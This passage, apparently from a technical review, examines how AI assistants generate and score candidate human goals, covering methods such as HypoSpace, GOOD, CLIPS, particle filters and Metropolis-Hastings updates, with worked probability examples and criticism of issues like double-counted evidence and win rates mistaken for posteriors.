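- **Causal diagrams.** The model learns which parts of a network respond when someone disturbs one part, and proposes diagrams of cause and effect that would produce those responses.
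- **Block structures.** The model gets a view from above and proposes arrangements of blocks that match it, with no block floating.
- **Genetic rules.** The model gets the traits of parents and offspring and proposes logical rules that link them.

Their main measure, recovery, is the number of different valid answers that the model finds, divided by the number that exist. In most tests, the model made exactly as many proposals as there were valid answers, so any repeat or mistake lowered the score. Three of the strongest models recovered the following shares:

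| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams, six nodes | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Causal diagrams, 160 valid answers | 71% | 72% | 58% |
| Blocks, 27 valid answers | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Blocks, 125 valid answers | 75% | 65% | 79% |
| Genetic rules, hardest level | 48% | 47% | 37% |

On the problems with 160 and 125 valid answers, every proposal was valid, so the losses came entirely from repetition. Chen and colleagues explain this with the formula above. If a few answers take up nearly all of a model's probability, finding the rest may take an enormous number of draws. This can't fully explain the results on the larger causal and block problems. Making 160 random draws from 160 equally likely answers would recover only about 63 per cent of them, and most of the scores on those problems are higher. The models could see their earlier proposals, which presumably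 helped them avoid some repeats.

Two obvious fixes, raising the temperature and making more proposals, did little to improve recovery. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. On the hardest genetic rules, as temperature rose from 0.2 to 0.7 to 1.0, GPT-4o's recovery went from 9 per cent to 14 to 11, and Claude Opus 4's from 23 to 17 to 25. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 46 to 50, well within the variation between runs. Making three times as many proposals changed recovery by −1 point for GPT-4o, +2 for Claude Opus 4 and −10 for Gemini. In theory, extra proposals can't reduce the number of distinct answers found, so Gemini's drop presumably reflects variation between runs or more mistakes as the history grew longer.

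The models were also bad at judging when they had finished. Given one observation that allowed 40 different rules, GPT-4o listed nine and described the list as complete. Grok-4 stopped at 22 and Gemini at 23, on the grounds that these were enough. A designer should therefore be wary of letting the model decide when its list of goals is complete.

Human goals differ in two important ways from the structured hypotheses that HypoSpace tests. First, recovery counts every valid answer equally, whereas an assistant can serve most people well with a list of common goals, though not the person who wants the face mask. Second, the stated facts alone determine whether a diagram or rule is valid, whereas judging whether a goal is plausible requires knowledge of how people live, which language models have in abundance. Current models may also cover more answers than those tested, the newest of which,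 GPT-5, dates from August 2025. But with goals too, a model can keep giving acceptable answers and still leave out most of the others.

### Getting a wider range of candidates

A simple way to get more varied candidates is to ask for many in one prompt rather than prompting separately for each. The earlier candidates are then in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them. Troshin and Fokkens (2025) found in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* that both this method and asking for one new answer at a time, with the earlier answers shown, gave more varied answers than parallel calls, at similar quality.

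But a list doesn't work with Fu and colleagues' stopping rule. Every goal on it appears once, so the formula gives a coverage of 0 regardless of the list's length, and the counts are no use as starting weights. A designer could instead ask for several lists separately and count how many contain each goal.

Candidates can also come from more than one model. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took open-ended questions from real users and asked 18 models for 50 answers to each. They scored each set of answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the best possible total. The best single model scored 23.8 per cent. Splitting the answers between the two best models gave no improvement on the test questions. Choosing the best model for each question would have scored 33.0 per cent, but that requires seeing all the answers first. A program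 trained to predict the best model from the question alone scored 26.3 per cent.

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a random number generator, rather than the language model, to make random choices. The model first names the decisions that will shape its answer. For each decision, it lists several options, and the generator picks one with equal chances. The model then lists options for the next decision in light of that choice. In the kitchen, the first decision might be what the ingredients are for, with eating, skin care and cleaning as options. If the generator picks skin care, a face mask is an obvious next suggestion, although it might never have appeared in a direct list of goals.

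In tests on open-ended chat with Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 answers from this method were as varied as 256 from list prompts, counting only answers of adequate quality. When asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, the model wrote several in the second person with this method, but only third-person stories with every other method.

A more varied set of candidates isn't always more likely to contain the right answer. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval*, had a model interpret figures in financial tables and used each interpretation to search a catalogue of accounting concepts. With one interpretation, the correct concept was among the top 200 results in 63 per cent of cases. With four from plain repeated sampling, at least one of the searches found it in 74 per cent. Asking the model to make the four differ lowered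 this to 66 per cent, and steering them towards different aspects of the figure lowered it to 68 per cent. The interpretations became more varied, but each was less likely to be right.

That result is the closest of these to goal inference, because there was one correct answer. Geng and colleagues measured how much acceptable answers differed, which suits stories better than guesses about a particular person. Four guesses is very few, and an assistant that can make 50 has more room for unlikely ones. A sensible compromise might be to take the common goals from repeated sampling and add some unusual ones using lists or random choices, though none of these experiments tested that with people's goals.

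An assistant that adds candidates this way can't treat how often it proposes a goal as the goal's probability. If it chooses at random between eating, skin care and cleaning, it will propose each about a third of the time, but far more than a third of people holding oats and yoghurt intend to eat them. To set the weights, the assistant has to judge separately how likely each goal is and how well it explains what the person has said and done.

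## Scoring candidates against what the person says and does

In the kitchen example, a formula gave the likelihoods because each of the six items had a known value for each goal. A shopper can answer a question in countless ways, and there are no known values for answers such as "nothing too sweet" from someone who wants a lemon cake. Researchers have found several ways to get the likelihoods from a language model instead.

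### Playing the person

A language model can give a probability to any text, including text that someone else wrote. The first version of GOOD, in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, relies on this. Its prompt contains the conversation so far and tells the model to role-play as a person who wants goal g. The program then takes the person's actual reply, u, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that the model reads and writes:

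log P(u | g) = sum over tokens of log P(token | goal g, conversation, earlier tokens)

It repeats this for every candidate and converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose the shopper replies "No dairy please". The model might give the three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 when it plays someone who wants a vegan cake, which multiply to 0.03. It might give them 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 when it plays someone who wants a chocolate cake, which multiply to 0.0015. The reply is 20 times as likely if the shopper wants a vegan cake, so with equal priors that goal has a probability of about 95 per cent. "Please" doesn't affect the result because it is equally likely under both goals.

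The method also scores an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model plays a person without being told what the person wants. If the candidates are cocoa and noodles and the person asks for "something refreshing", that reply is more likely under the Unspecified Goal than under either candidate. This suggests that a goal is missing, so the program requests new candidates and scores the list again. The check works on any sentence, but it catches a missing goal only when every listed goal scores worse than the Unspecified Goal. For example, suppose the person is making a face mask, but the list includes only a parfait. "I've got the oats, yoghurt and honey" is probably more likely under the parfait than under the Unspecified Goal, so the program wouldn't request new candidates and the face mask would stay off the list.

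Scoring by role-play requires the probabilities of words the model didn't generate. The researchers could get these only from open models, so they used Llama 3. The probabilities also describe how the model would talk if it had the goal, which may not be how this person talks. Small errors compound over a long reply. If each of 30 tokens is 10 per cent more likely under one goal than another because of its tone, the first goal is favoured by a factor of 1.1³⁰, or about 17. Averaging over tokens would shrink the error, but it would shrink the real evidence just as much.

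The later version of GOOD dropped role-play, although Ghose and colleagues still used it as a baseline for their cooking robot.

### A planner for actions, a language model for words

People also reveal their goals by what they do, and a planner can work out whether a step to the left brings someone closer to a gem behind two locked doors. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, therefore used a planner to score actions and a language model to score words. Their system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a joint plan for both players, carries out their own part and sometimes mentions a piece of the plan aloud. Leaving out terms that are the same for every goal, the rule is

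P(goal, plan | evidence) ∝ P(goal, plan) × product over steps of [P(action | state, plan) × P(words | state, plan)]

The planner estimates the cost of reaching the goal after each possible action, and the noisily rational formula turns these costs into P(action | state, plan). For the words, CLIPS runs the plan forward, picks out the important actions and considers the short commands that someone could make from them, such as "unlock, you, key 1, door 1". The language model sees a few examples of commands and matching sentences, then gives the probability of the person's actual sentence for each command:

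P(words | state, plan) = sum over commands of P(words | command) × P(command | state, plan)

The language model only has to score how natural "Can you unlock the door for me?" is as a way to express a command, while the planner works out why someone would want the door open. Since the two likelihoods multiply, movements that favour one plan by 2 to 1 and words that favour it by 3 to 1 together favour it by 6 to 1.

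CLIPS leaves the assistant's own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still so far could conclude that the person was pursuing a goal that needed no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid world, where a player wants one of four gems and each door opens with a key of the same colour. In one problem, the player asks for a red key when there are three, and CLIPS infers which one from the player's movements. The researchers also showed the problems to 100 people, each of whom saw 15 and marked the gems the player might want.

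| Method | Average probability given to the true goal | Correlation with people's average judgements |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V, prompted directly | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| People | 0.67 | – |

A typical participant's correlation with the average was 0.85, so CLIPS matched the average better than most participants did. Using both words and actions helped, since actions alone did little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing. The GPT-4V result is mainly of historical interest because that model saw only the final frame of each animation and newer models reason much better.

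CLIPS used language models that were already old at the time. The researchers chose base models, which have not had further training to follow instructions, because their probabilities were more spread out. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one wording will give a tiny likelihood to any other wording a person might choose.

The main obstacle to using CLIPS with an open set of goals is that its planner needs a formal description of the world and of every goal. These experiments enumerated all the goals, plans and commands, but a new goal written in words would first have to be translated correctly into a formal description. CLIPS is also built on the assumption that people talk about steps in a plan, so it has no natural way to handle a remark like "I'm allergic to milk".

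### Predicting what the person would do

A language model can replace the planner too. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) ask a model to imagine the person's situation under each hypothesis and assign a probability to every available action. Once the person acts, ordinary code looks up the probability of that action under each hypothesis and applies Bayes' rule.

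In their main test, someone walks through a set of rooms, choosing among a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. They go far enough to see the Japanese restaurant, then turn round and eat Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, this suggests that they like Japanese food best and Chinese second. If it was open, the walk doesn't fit any firm preference. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses, which all started with the same probability. When the restaurant was closed, the method gave 48 per cent to the hypothesis "Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican", while GPT-4o gave it 1 per cent when asked directly for the probabilities. When the restaurant was open, the method gave the same hypothesis 0.3 per cent.

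A second experiment compared results from seven language models on ten walks with an exact Bayesian calculation. The results correlated significantly with the exact ones for all seven models when code applied Bayes' rule, but for only three when the language model also did the arithmetic. The smaller models could often judge what someone with a given preference would do but couldn't combine the judgements.

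The method also did well on 300 questions about people searching for things in an apartment. It answered 67.5 per cent correctly, compared with 34 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 74 per cent for human participants. But it got only 47 per cent on questions where the person searching had a false belief about where things were, while an earlier system that used a fine-tuned model and a planner got 68 per cent.

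Real actions may not be on the model's list of predictions. In a scenario about a colleague's lunches, Gelpí and colleagues had the model predict six possible actions and then compared the colleague's actual choice with each. They turned the similarities into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each similarity by the sum of all the exponentials. The likelihood is then

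P(observed action | goal) ≈ sum over predicted actions of weight × P(predicted action | goal)

This let the system infer a taste for Thai and Indian food, even though the colleague chose something else at three of four meals because of illness or a lack of options. The system gave these preferences a weight of 37 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under direct prompting.

But the weights can make the evidence count for much less than it should. Suppose the observed action has a similarity of 0.9 to one prediction and 0.5 to the other five. The close match gets a weight of only 23 per cent, and the others get 15 per cent each. If one goal gave the matching action a probability of 0.8 and another gave it 0.1, the evidence should favour the first goal by 8 to 1. With these weights, it favours the first by only 1.3 to 1, assuming each goal's remaining probability is spread evenly over the other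 five predictions.

A program that predicts a single action causes the opposite problem. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes programs that describe how someone behaves. The action a program predicts gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With six actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action gets 0.9 and each of the others gets 0.02, so one wrong prediction lowers a program's score by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted correctly. If a program for making a parfait predicts that the person will fetch yoghurt next, and they fetch honey first, its score drops as much as if they had fetched milk, which a parfait doesn't use.

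Language models can also infer too little from a single action. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a block-stacking example in which a model gave every candidate goal the same likelihood after one move, reasoning that the move didn't single any of them out. But evidence can favour one goal without ruling out the others, as the oats did in the kitchen.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tries this kind of prediction with people and a robot arm. A person and the robot work from opposite sides of a table to build one structure from coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how the structure should look from their side. For each picture the person might have, GPT-5.4 nano lists actions the person would plausibly take. A further call compares these with what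 the person has done and returns a score, which is used as the likelihood.

Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. They finished the task every time with the full system, in 5.2 steps on average, and with a version that did not estimate their goal, in 6.4 steps. Four of the five gave up when the robot used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error. Average trust scores were 84.9 for the full system, 81.1 for the version without goal estimates and 57.1 for the reinforcement learning policy.

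The gain from goal inference was therefore about one step, in a group of five. The robot had only four pictures to choose from, and the system updated its belief only twice per task. Its belief in the correct picture rose with each update, which is more direct evidence that the scoring worked. However, each comparison covers the person's whole history, so a designer who multiplies each new score into the previous belief will count the early actions again, and evidence of 3 to 1 that is counted twice becomes 9 to 1.

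### Judging candidates in pairs

A language model can read the conversation and judge which of two goals fits better, without predicting anything. The revised GOOD works this way. Ma and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models judge more reliably when they compare two options. The method also works with models whose token probabilities aren't available, because it doesn't need them.

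Each candidate is a list of goals, and GOOD samples 30 per cent of the possible pairs of candidates. For each pair, the model outputs one of four answers: the first is likelier, the second is likelier, both are equally likely, or both are equally unlikely. If one candidate is likelier, it gets two win points and the other gets two loss points. If both are equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both are equally unlikely, each gets one loss point.

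The points go into a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. Its parameters are α = win points + 1 and β = loss points + 1, and

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1))

A candidate counts as certain enough to act on if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance at most 0.02. The action planner also receives the other candidates and can ask the person about them. GOOD removes candidates that lose too often.

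A candidate with two outright wins and no losses has a mean of 5/6, or 0.83, and fails. A candidate with three outright wins and no losses has a mean of 7/8, or 0.875, and passes. A candidate with one outright loss needs eight outright wins to pass. The variance threshold has no effect at these settings, because β is never below 1, so a mean of 0.85 requires α to be at least 6, and by then the variance has already fallen to 0.015.

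Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and GOOD would sample about 14 of them, so the average candidate takes part in fewer than three comparisons per round. Many good candidates can't pass in one round even if they win every time. The published procedure doesn't appear to reset the points between rounds. If it doesn't, these candidates would have more chances to pass, but comparisons made before the shopper mentioned an allergy would still count afterwards.

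### Why a win rate is not a posterior

The Beta distribution describes how often a candidate wins comparisons, not how probable it is that the person has that goal. Suppose a judge compares every pair of three breakfasts and always picks the more probable one. The table shows two possible posteriors, one where the probabilities are close and one with a clear favorite.

| Goal | Close case | Clear case | Mean win rate in both |
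|---|---|---|---|
| Parfait | 40% | 98% | 83% |
| Smoothie | 35% | 1.5% | 50% |
| Oatmeal | 25% | 0.5% | 17% |

The order is the same in both cases, so the win rates are also the same. They add up to 150 per cent, and the assistant can't tell from them whether it can safely set out the tall glass.

A win rate also depends on how many other candidates are on the list. Parfait fails the 0.85 threshold here even when its posterior is 98 per cent, because it has only two other candidates to beat. If someone adds an absurd candidate, "polish the table", parfait gets a third win and passes, even in the close case, although the person has done nothing new.

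More comparisons reduce the variance in the same misleading way. Asking the model about the same conversation another hundred times makes the estimate of its average answer more precise but adds no evidence about the person. An outright win is also worth two points, so one answer counts as two observations in the distribution.

The model is also asked which list better represents what the person wants. Unlike a likelihood, the answer already accounts for how common each goal is, so multiplying it by a prior would count that twice. The prompt also includes a rule that the chosen list shouldn't contain anything dangerous to the person. This is sensible for choosing actions, but if the person does have a dangerous goal, its low score keeps the assistant from recognizing it.

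Pairwise answers could produce a posterior if each included an estimate of how much more likely one goal was than the other. If parfait is three times as likely as smoothie, and smoothie is twice as likely as oatmeal, the odds are 6 to 2 to 1, which gives probabilities of 67, 22 and 11 per cent. This assumes that exactly one goal is true and that the model's ratios are consistent. GOOD's simpler points don't require exactly one goal to be true, but they can only rank candidates.

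### The ranking test

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on its own with 30 multiple-choice questions. In one version, they wrote four rephrasings of each of the five answers, which gave 20 candidate "goals". They counted a method as correct if it ranked any rephrasing of the right answer first. In the other version, a model saw only the question and wrote ten candidates, so the right answer might not be among them. They averaged the results over three runs.

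| Method | True answer among 20 candidates | Generated candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 100% | 33% |
| Name the likeliest, GPT-5.4 mini | 59% | 32% |
| Name the likeliest, GPT-4.1 mini | 63% | 34% |
| Give all the probabilities, GPT-5.4 mini | 61% | 27% |
| Give all the probabilities, GPT-4.1 mini | 56% | 33% |
| Answer directly from the question | – | 37% |
| Answer from a summary | – | 33% |

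When the models generated the candidates, the best and worst scoring methods differed by about three questions out of 30, and pairwise comparison lost its advantage. The models got at most 37 per cent right when answering directly, so they probably didn't know most of the answers and couldn't have included them among the candidates for a scoring method to choose.

The 100 per cent is harder to interpret. The first version of GOOD had a similar test with 20 rephrasings, in which the original wording of the correct answer served as the person's words. The program chose the rephrasing that made that wording most probable, so a model could succeed by recognizing a paraphrase without knowing any science. Llama 3 scored 94.4 per cent with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 88.3 per cent with 70 billion. The description of the revised test doesn't make clear whether the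 pairwise judge also saw the correct wording. If it did, the perfect score mainly shows that the judge can match paraphrases. If it didn't, comparing answers in pairs somehow produced a perfect score from models that otherwise missed about 40 per cent. Even then, a method with 90 per cent accuracy would have about a 4 per cent chance of answering all 30 questions correctly.

The questions have little to do with human goals. Their title and source suggest they come from a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. *LLM Science Exam*, by Xinyao0118, describes the contest's questions as difficult science questions written by a language model. One is about the most popular explanation of the shower-curtain effect, in which a curtain billows inwards during a shower. Such a question has the same right answer whoever asks it, but a shopper may want several things at once, change their mind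 or be undecided. The test includes none of this. Its clearest lesson for goal inference is the drop from 100 to 33 per cent when the right candidate may be missing.

### Wording, length and order

Two descriptions of the same goal can get different scores. In the role-play method, "a cake with no dairy" puts the word "dairy" in the prompt, which makes the model more likely to use it. If that raises the probability of "dairy" in the shopper's reply from 0.5 to 0.8, that description gets 1.6 times the likelihood of "a vegan cake", although both explain the reply equally well. GOOD's ranking tests don't show these differences because they count any of the four rephrasings as correct. A designer can reduce the effect by writing each goal in several ways and averaging the likelihoods.

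The length of a candidate matters most when a model compares lists. GOOD deliberately mixes vague lists with specific ones, so the model may have to choose between "cake ingredients" and "vanilla cake for 12, no dairy, pink candles". The short list is at least as probable because it is more general. But if the model is asked which list is more "representative", it may well choose the long one because it repeats more of the conversation, even if the shopper never asked for candles.

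The prompt has to list one candidate first, and the order can affect the result. If two goals are equally good but the model picks the first instead of calling a tie, the first gets two win points and the second gets two loss points. The second then needs eight outright wins to pass the threshold. The designer can ask again with the order reversed and treat contradictory answers as a tie, but this doubles the number of queries.

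The experiments with GOOD and the restaurants show that the form of the request can matter a great deal. When Gelpí and colleagues put all the steps of their method into one prompt, the results correlated significantly with the exact calculation for only two of the six models they tried. Making a separate call for each hypothesis and doing the arithmetic in code worked for all six. None of these experiments varied wording, length or order separately, so they don't show how large each effect is.

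## Updating the candidates as evidence arrives

As a person keeps talking and acting, an assistant has to combine each new score with the old ones, drop candidates that no longer fit and add new ones. A particle filter does all of this. With enough particles, its weights approach the true posterior, provided the program can compute every probability used in them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' word-guessing filter meets this condition because it draws its proposals from simple letter statistics.

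### Why the filter divides by Q

Each new word that the filter draws from its proposal distribution Q gets the starting weight

weight = P(goal, plans, actions) / Q(goal)

The numerator is the word's prior times its likelihood, which covers every action from the first block onwards. After resampling, the program merges identical words by adding their weights.

Suppose two words are equally common and explain the blocks equally well, but Q produces "sink" with probability 0.75 and "wink" with probability 0.25. Of 40 proposals, about 30 will be "sink" and 10 "wink", so with equal weights "sink" would end up with about 75 per cent of the total. Dividing by Q gives each copy of "sink" a weight of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each copy of "wink" a weight of 1/0.25, or 4. The weights for each word then add up to about 40, making the two words equally probable.

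The correction works on average, but it can be very noisy with few particles. Suppose a goal has a true posterior of 1 per cent and Q proposes it once in 1,000 draws. A batch of 20 proposals will include it only 2 per cent of the time, but when it appears, the division gives it about 35 per cent of the batch's weight. These errors roughly cancel over many runs, but not for a person at home who experiences only one.

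### Guessing words from blocks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the filter with 100 people on 16 scenarios. Each participant watched eight animations of someone stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and could add or remove guesses at each pause. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. A correct answer earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses. Some scenarios were misleading, for example because the opening moves suggested the wrong word.

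The researchers measured how much each method's probabilities overlapped with people's guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Compared with people's guesses | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Filter, with 2 to 50 particles | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inference over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Proposals alone, without weighting by actions | 0.30–0.32 |
| Other people's guesses | 0.44 |

The filter matched people most closely when it had only two particles. The differences between methods were small, though, and every method matched people much less closely than people matched one another.

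For an assistant, being right matters more than resembling a human guesser. Weighting improved accuracy most when the proposals were poor. Proposals that completed the latest tower gave the true word an average probability of about 0.14 without the filter and 0.16 to 0.18 with it. Cruder proposals, which completed any tower on the table, gave it 0.07 without the filter and 0.12 to 0.16 with it. A filter can therefore make up for much of a bad proposer's weakness, as long as the right goal is proposed at all.

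The prior also mattered. The researchers tried raw word frequencies from large collections of text, and flattened versions of them. The version that best matched people's guesses had a temperature of 4, which in the usual definition means taking the fourth root, so that a word 10,000 times as common as another counts as only 10 times as likely. Raw frequencies matched much less well, and adding particles did not help. People playing a word game evidently consider a much wider range of words than everyday text would suggest. But the test measured only fit to people's guesses, so a flatter prior isn't necessarily more accurate.

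### Keeping the division with a language model

A language model can replace the letter statistics, and the weights can still be computed, if the rest of the problem is simple enough. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), the hypotheses are rules about scenes of coloured blocks, such as "the majority of blocks is red". GPT-4 Turbo reads the current rules and the latest result, then rewrites the rules that fit worst and keeps the best unchanged. A second model translates each rule into code, so a program can check it against every result so far. A rule's prior is inversely proportional to its number of words, and each new rule's weight is divided by the probability of proposing it.

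The paper uses these components to prove that if the old weights are correct on average, the new ones are too. The method predicted 6.55 of 8 test scenes correctly on average. A method that revised its rules against all the results at once scored 6.18, and people scored 5.26.

A prior based on word count is reasonable for a puzzle but poor for goals. "Make an oat face mask" has five words and "make oatmeal" has two, so the face mask would start out 2.5 times less probable, regardless of what people do with oats.

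The result of a filter with few particles also depends on the order of the evidence, unlike that of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the same likelihoods in any order. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer version of the method to model this effect in people. People who see the numbers 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 in that order tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stay there. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on "multiples of three" and ignore the 31. The model showed the same pattern. With 20 particles instead of 70, it also reproduced the stronger order effect in people who had to memorize other numbers at the same time.

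That result supports a theory of human thinking, but it should concern anyone building an assistant. If the first item someone takes out of the cupboard is oats, a filter that tracks only a few candidate goals may keep only breakfasts and discard the goal of making a face mask before the evidence for it arrives.

### When the program can't compute the probabilities

Many systems use a language model that returns only text, so they can't compute how probable a given proposal was or what prior probability the model would give to a sentence. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) shows what remains of the method without these probabilities.

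Their hypotheses are written instructions for predicting a number or a label, for example "answer 1 if the sum of the digits is even". The program keeps ten of them. At each step, it gives a language model a batch of ten examples and a hypothesis's predictions for them, and the model writes a revised hypothesis. The program then accepts or rejects the revision.

The standard rule for such decisions, Metropolis-Hastings, accepts a move from hypothesis θ to hypothesis θ′ with probability

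α = min(1, [P(data | θ′) P(θ′)] / [P(data | θ) P(θ)] × q(θ | θ′) / q(θ′ | θ))

Here q(θ′ | θ) is the probability of proposing θ′ when the current hypothesis is θ. In the long run, a program that follows this rule visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. The ratio of q values corrects for some hypotheses being proposed more often than others, as the division by Q does in the word filter.

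Zhang and colleagues can compute neither the priors nor the q values, so they drop both and keep the likelihoods:

α = min(1, P(batch | θ′) / P(batch | θ))

If the model's proposals don't depend on the current hypothesis and the batch stays the same, the program spends time on each hypothesis in proportion to q times the likelihood. The model's probability of proposing a hypothesis, q, therefore takes the place of the prior, even though the model has already read the batch when it makes its proposals.

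The researchers describe the rule as a practical approximation, and it worked well. They also tested a particle filter that weights each hypothesis by its fit to the last 40 examples, again without priors or q values. The baseline was an earlier method that keeps one hypothesis and accepts every revision.

| Task | Baseline, one run | Baseline, five runs combined | Accept or reject | Particle filter |
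|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (squared error) | 8.7 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Polynomial (squared error) | 74.8 | 28.3 | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Is the digit sum even? (accuracy) | 87% | 67% | 91% | 100% |
| Is there a zero? (accuracy) | 78% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

One of the two new methods was best or tied for best on six of the seven tasks. When the researchers made the program accept every revision, accuracy on the digit-sum task fell from 97 to 75 per cent. So even the stripped-down rule helps stop bad revisions from replacing good hypotheses. Its running time is about 15 times that of a single baseline run.

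These results provide little evidence about whether the probabilities are right. Each task came with 100 training examples, and on a task like the digit sum, a program can be too confident in the rule that fits them without scoring any worse. But a shopper may make only three remarks that fit several goals, and an assistant that is too confident in one goal could buy the wrong cake.

### Counting the same evidence twice

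Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the person makes a remark with a likelihood of 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other. Bayes' rule gives 80:20. Now let a language model read the remark before it proposes goals. If it reasons perfectly, 80 of its 100 proposals will be the better-supported goal. A program that then multiplies by the likelihood gets

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

which comes to 94:6. The person spoke once, but the remark has counted twice. If the remark enters the calculation a third time, the result is 98:2.

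Dividing by Q fixes this. The prior times the likelihood is 0.4 for the first goal and 0.1 for the second, so each copy of the first has a weight of 0.4/0.8 and each copy of the second has a weight of 0.1/0.2. Both weights equal 0.5, so the 80:20 split stays the same.

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the division because most commercial interfaces don't reveal the probabilities. The program tracks four hypotheses about what a character in a story is thinking. At each step, the language model reads the story up to and including the latest action and updates every hypothesis. It then rates how likely that same action was under each hypothesis, choosing from six options that range from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The rating becomes the hypothesis's weight.

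The program improved answers on several tests of reasoning about other minds. In a test about people searching a home, however, it helped with questions about the person's beliefs but not with those about the person's goal. On the goal questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 40 to 38 per cent, Llama 3.3's fell from 43 to 28 per cent, and two other models also did worse. Double counting may not be the reason, since the hypotheses mainly described beliefs, but the result still counts against using this kind of filter to infer goals.

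Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, found a way round the problem while choosing yes-or-no questions about patients to predict who will return to hospital. If the language model proposes questions without seeing any data, it draws them from its own prior, so the priors and q values in the Metropolis-Hastings rule cancel and the likelihood ratio that Zhang and colleagues use is exactly right. But most questions proposed this way are irrelevant. If the model sees all the data and reasons perfectly, everything in the rule cancels and the program should accept every proposal, so it can no longer use the data to reject a bad one.

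Feng and colleagues therefore show the model a random part of the data, such as half, and score its proposals on the rest. An assistant with six remarks from a shopper could put three in the prompt and score with the other three, so that each remark would count once per round, then repeat with a different split. They prove that, as the data grow, their method settles on the best set of questions even if the language model reasons inconsistently.

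The proof assumes a great many independent observations. A shopper's remarks build on one another, and after the first remark there is only one observation, which can't be split. The most revealing clue may also fall in the half that the model isn't given. If that clue is the trip to the bathroom mirror, the model will probably propose only breakfasts in that round. Fu and colleagues' joystick robot largely avoids the choice, because its prompt leaves out the movements used for scoring.

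Another option is to skip the explicit Bayesian calculation. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to output goals together with their posterior probabilities. This removes the formula that could count the same evidence twice, but a designer can't inspect a separate prior or likelihood to find out why a probability is wrong.

### Five hypotheses about a chat user

*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies a filter of this kind to chat assistants. The system keeps five hypotheses about the style of answer a user wants, such as "concise, direct instructions", and updates their weights when the user picks one of several replies. For each hypothesis, a language model scores every reply by how well it would suit a user with that preference, and the noisily rational formula with β = 1 turns the scores into choice probabilities. The system then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability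 of the user's choice under that hypothesis and normalizes the weights. For example, suppose three replies, starting with the shortest, score 2, 1 and 0 for a user who likes brevity and 0, 1 and 2 for one who likes detail. The probability of picking the shortest reply is 0.67 under the first hypothesis and 0.09 under the second, so that choice multiplies the odds of brevity over detail by about 7.

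Before any hypothesis is updated, a gate checks whether the turn contains usable evidence about preferences. On PRISM, a collection of real people's choices, the gate skipped 49 per cent of turns, including greetings and cases where one reply was better for anyone. On the remaining turns, the language model revises or replaces each hypothesis, and then the weights change.

The system resamples when the weights become too uneven. It measures this with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Five equal weights give 5, while one weight of 90 per cent and four of 2.5 per cent give 1.2. Resampling creates duplicates, so the system merges similar hypotheses and asks the model for new kinds of preferences. This method predicted 59 per cent of later choices correctly, compared with 56 per cent for rewording the duplicates. At the end of a session, the system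 stores the hypotheses in long-term memory with topic labels.

The objection in the last section also applies to the weights, because the language model revises the hypotheses in light of a choice and the method then uses the same choice to reweight them. A replacement also appears to inherit the weight of the hypothesis it replaces. If "likes short answers" has reached 60 per cent and the model swaps it for "likes cited sources", the new hypothesis starts with support that came from evidence for the old one. Shen and colleagues treat the weights as a ranking, and say their checks show that the scores are consistent, not that they are calibrated.

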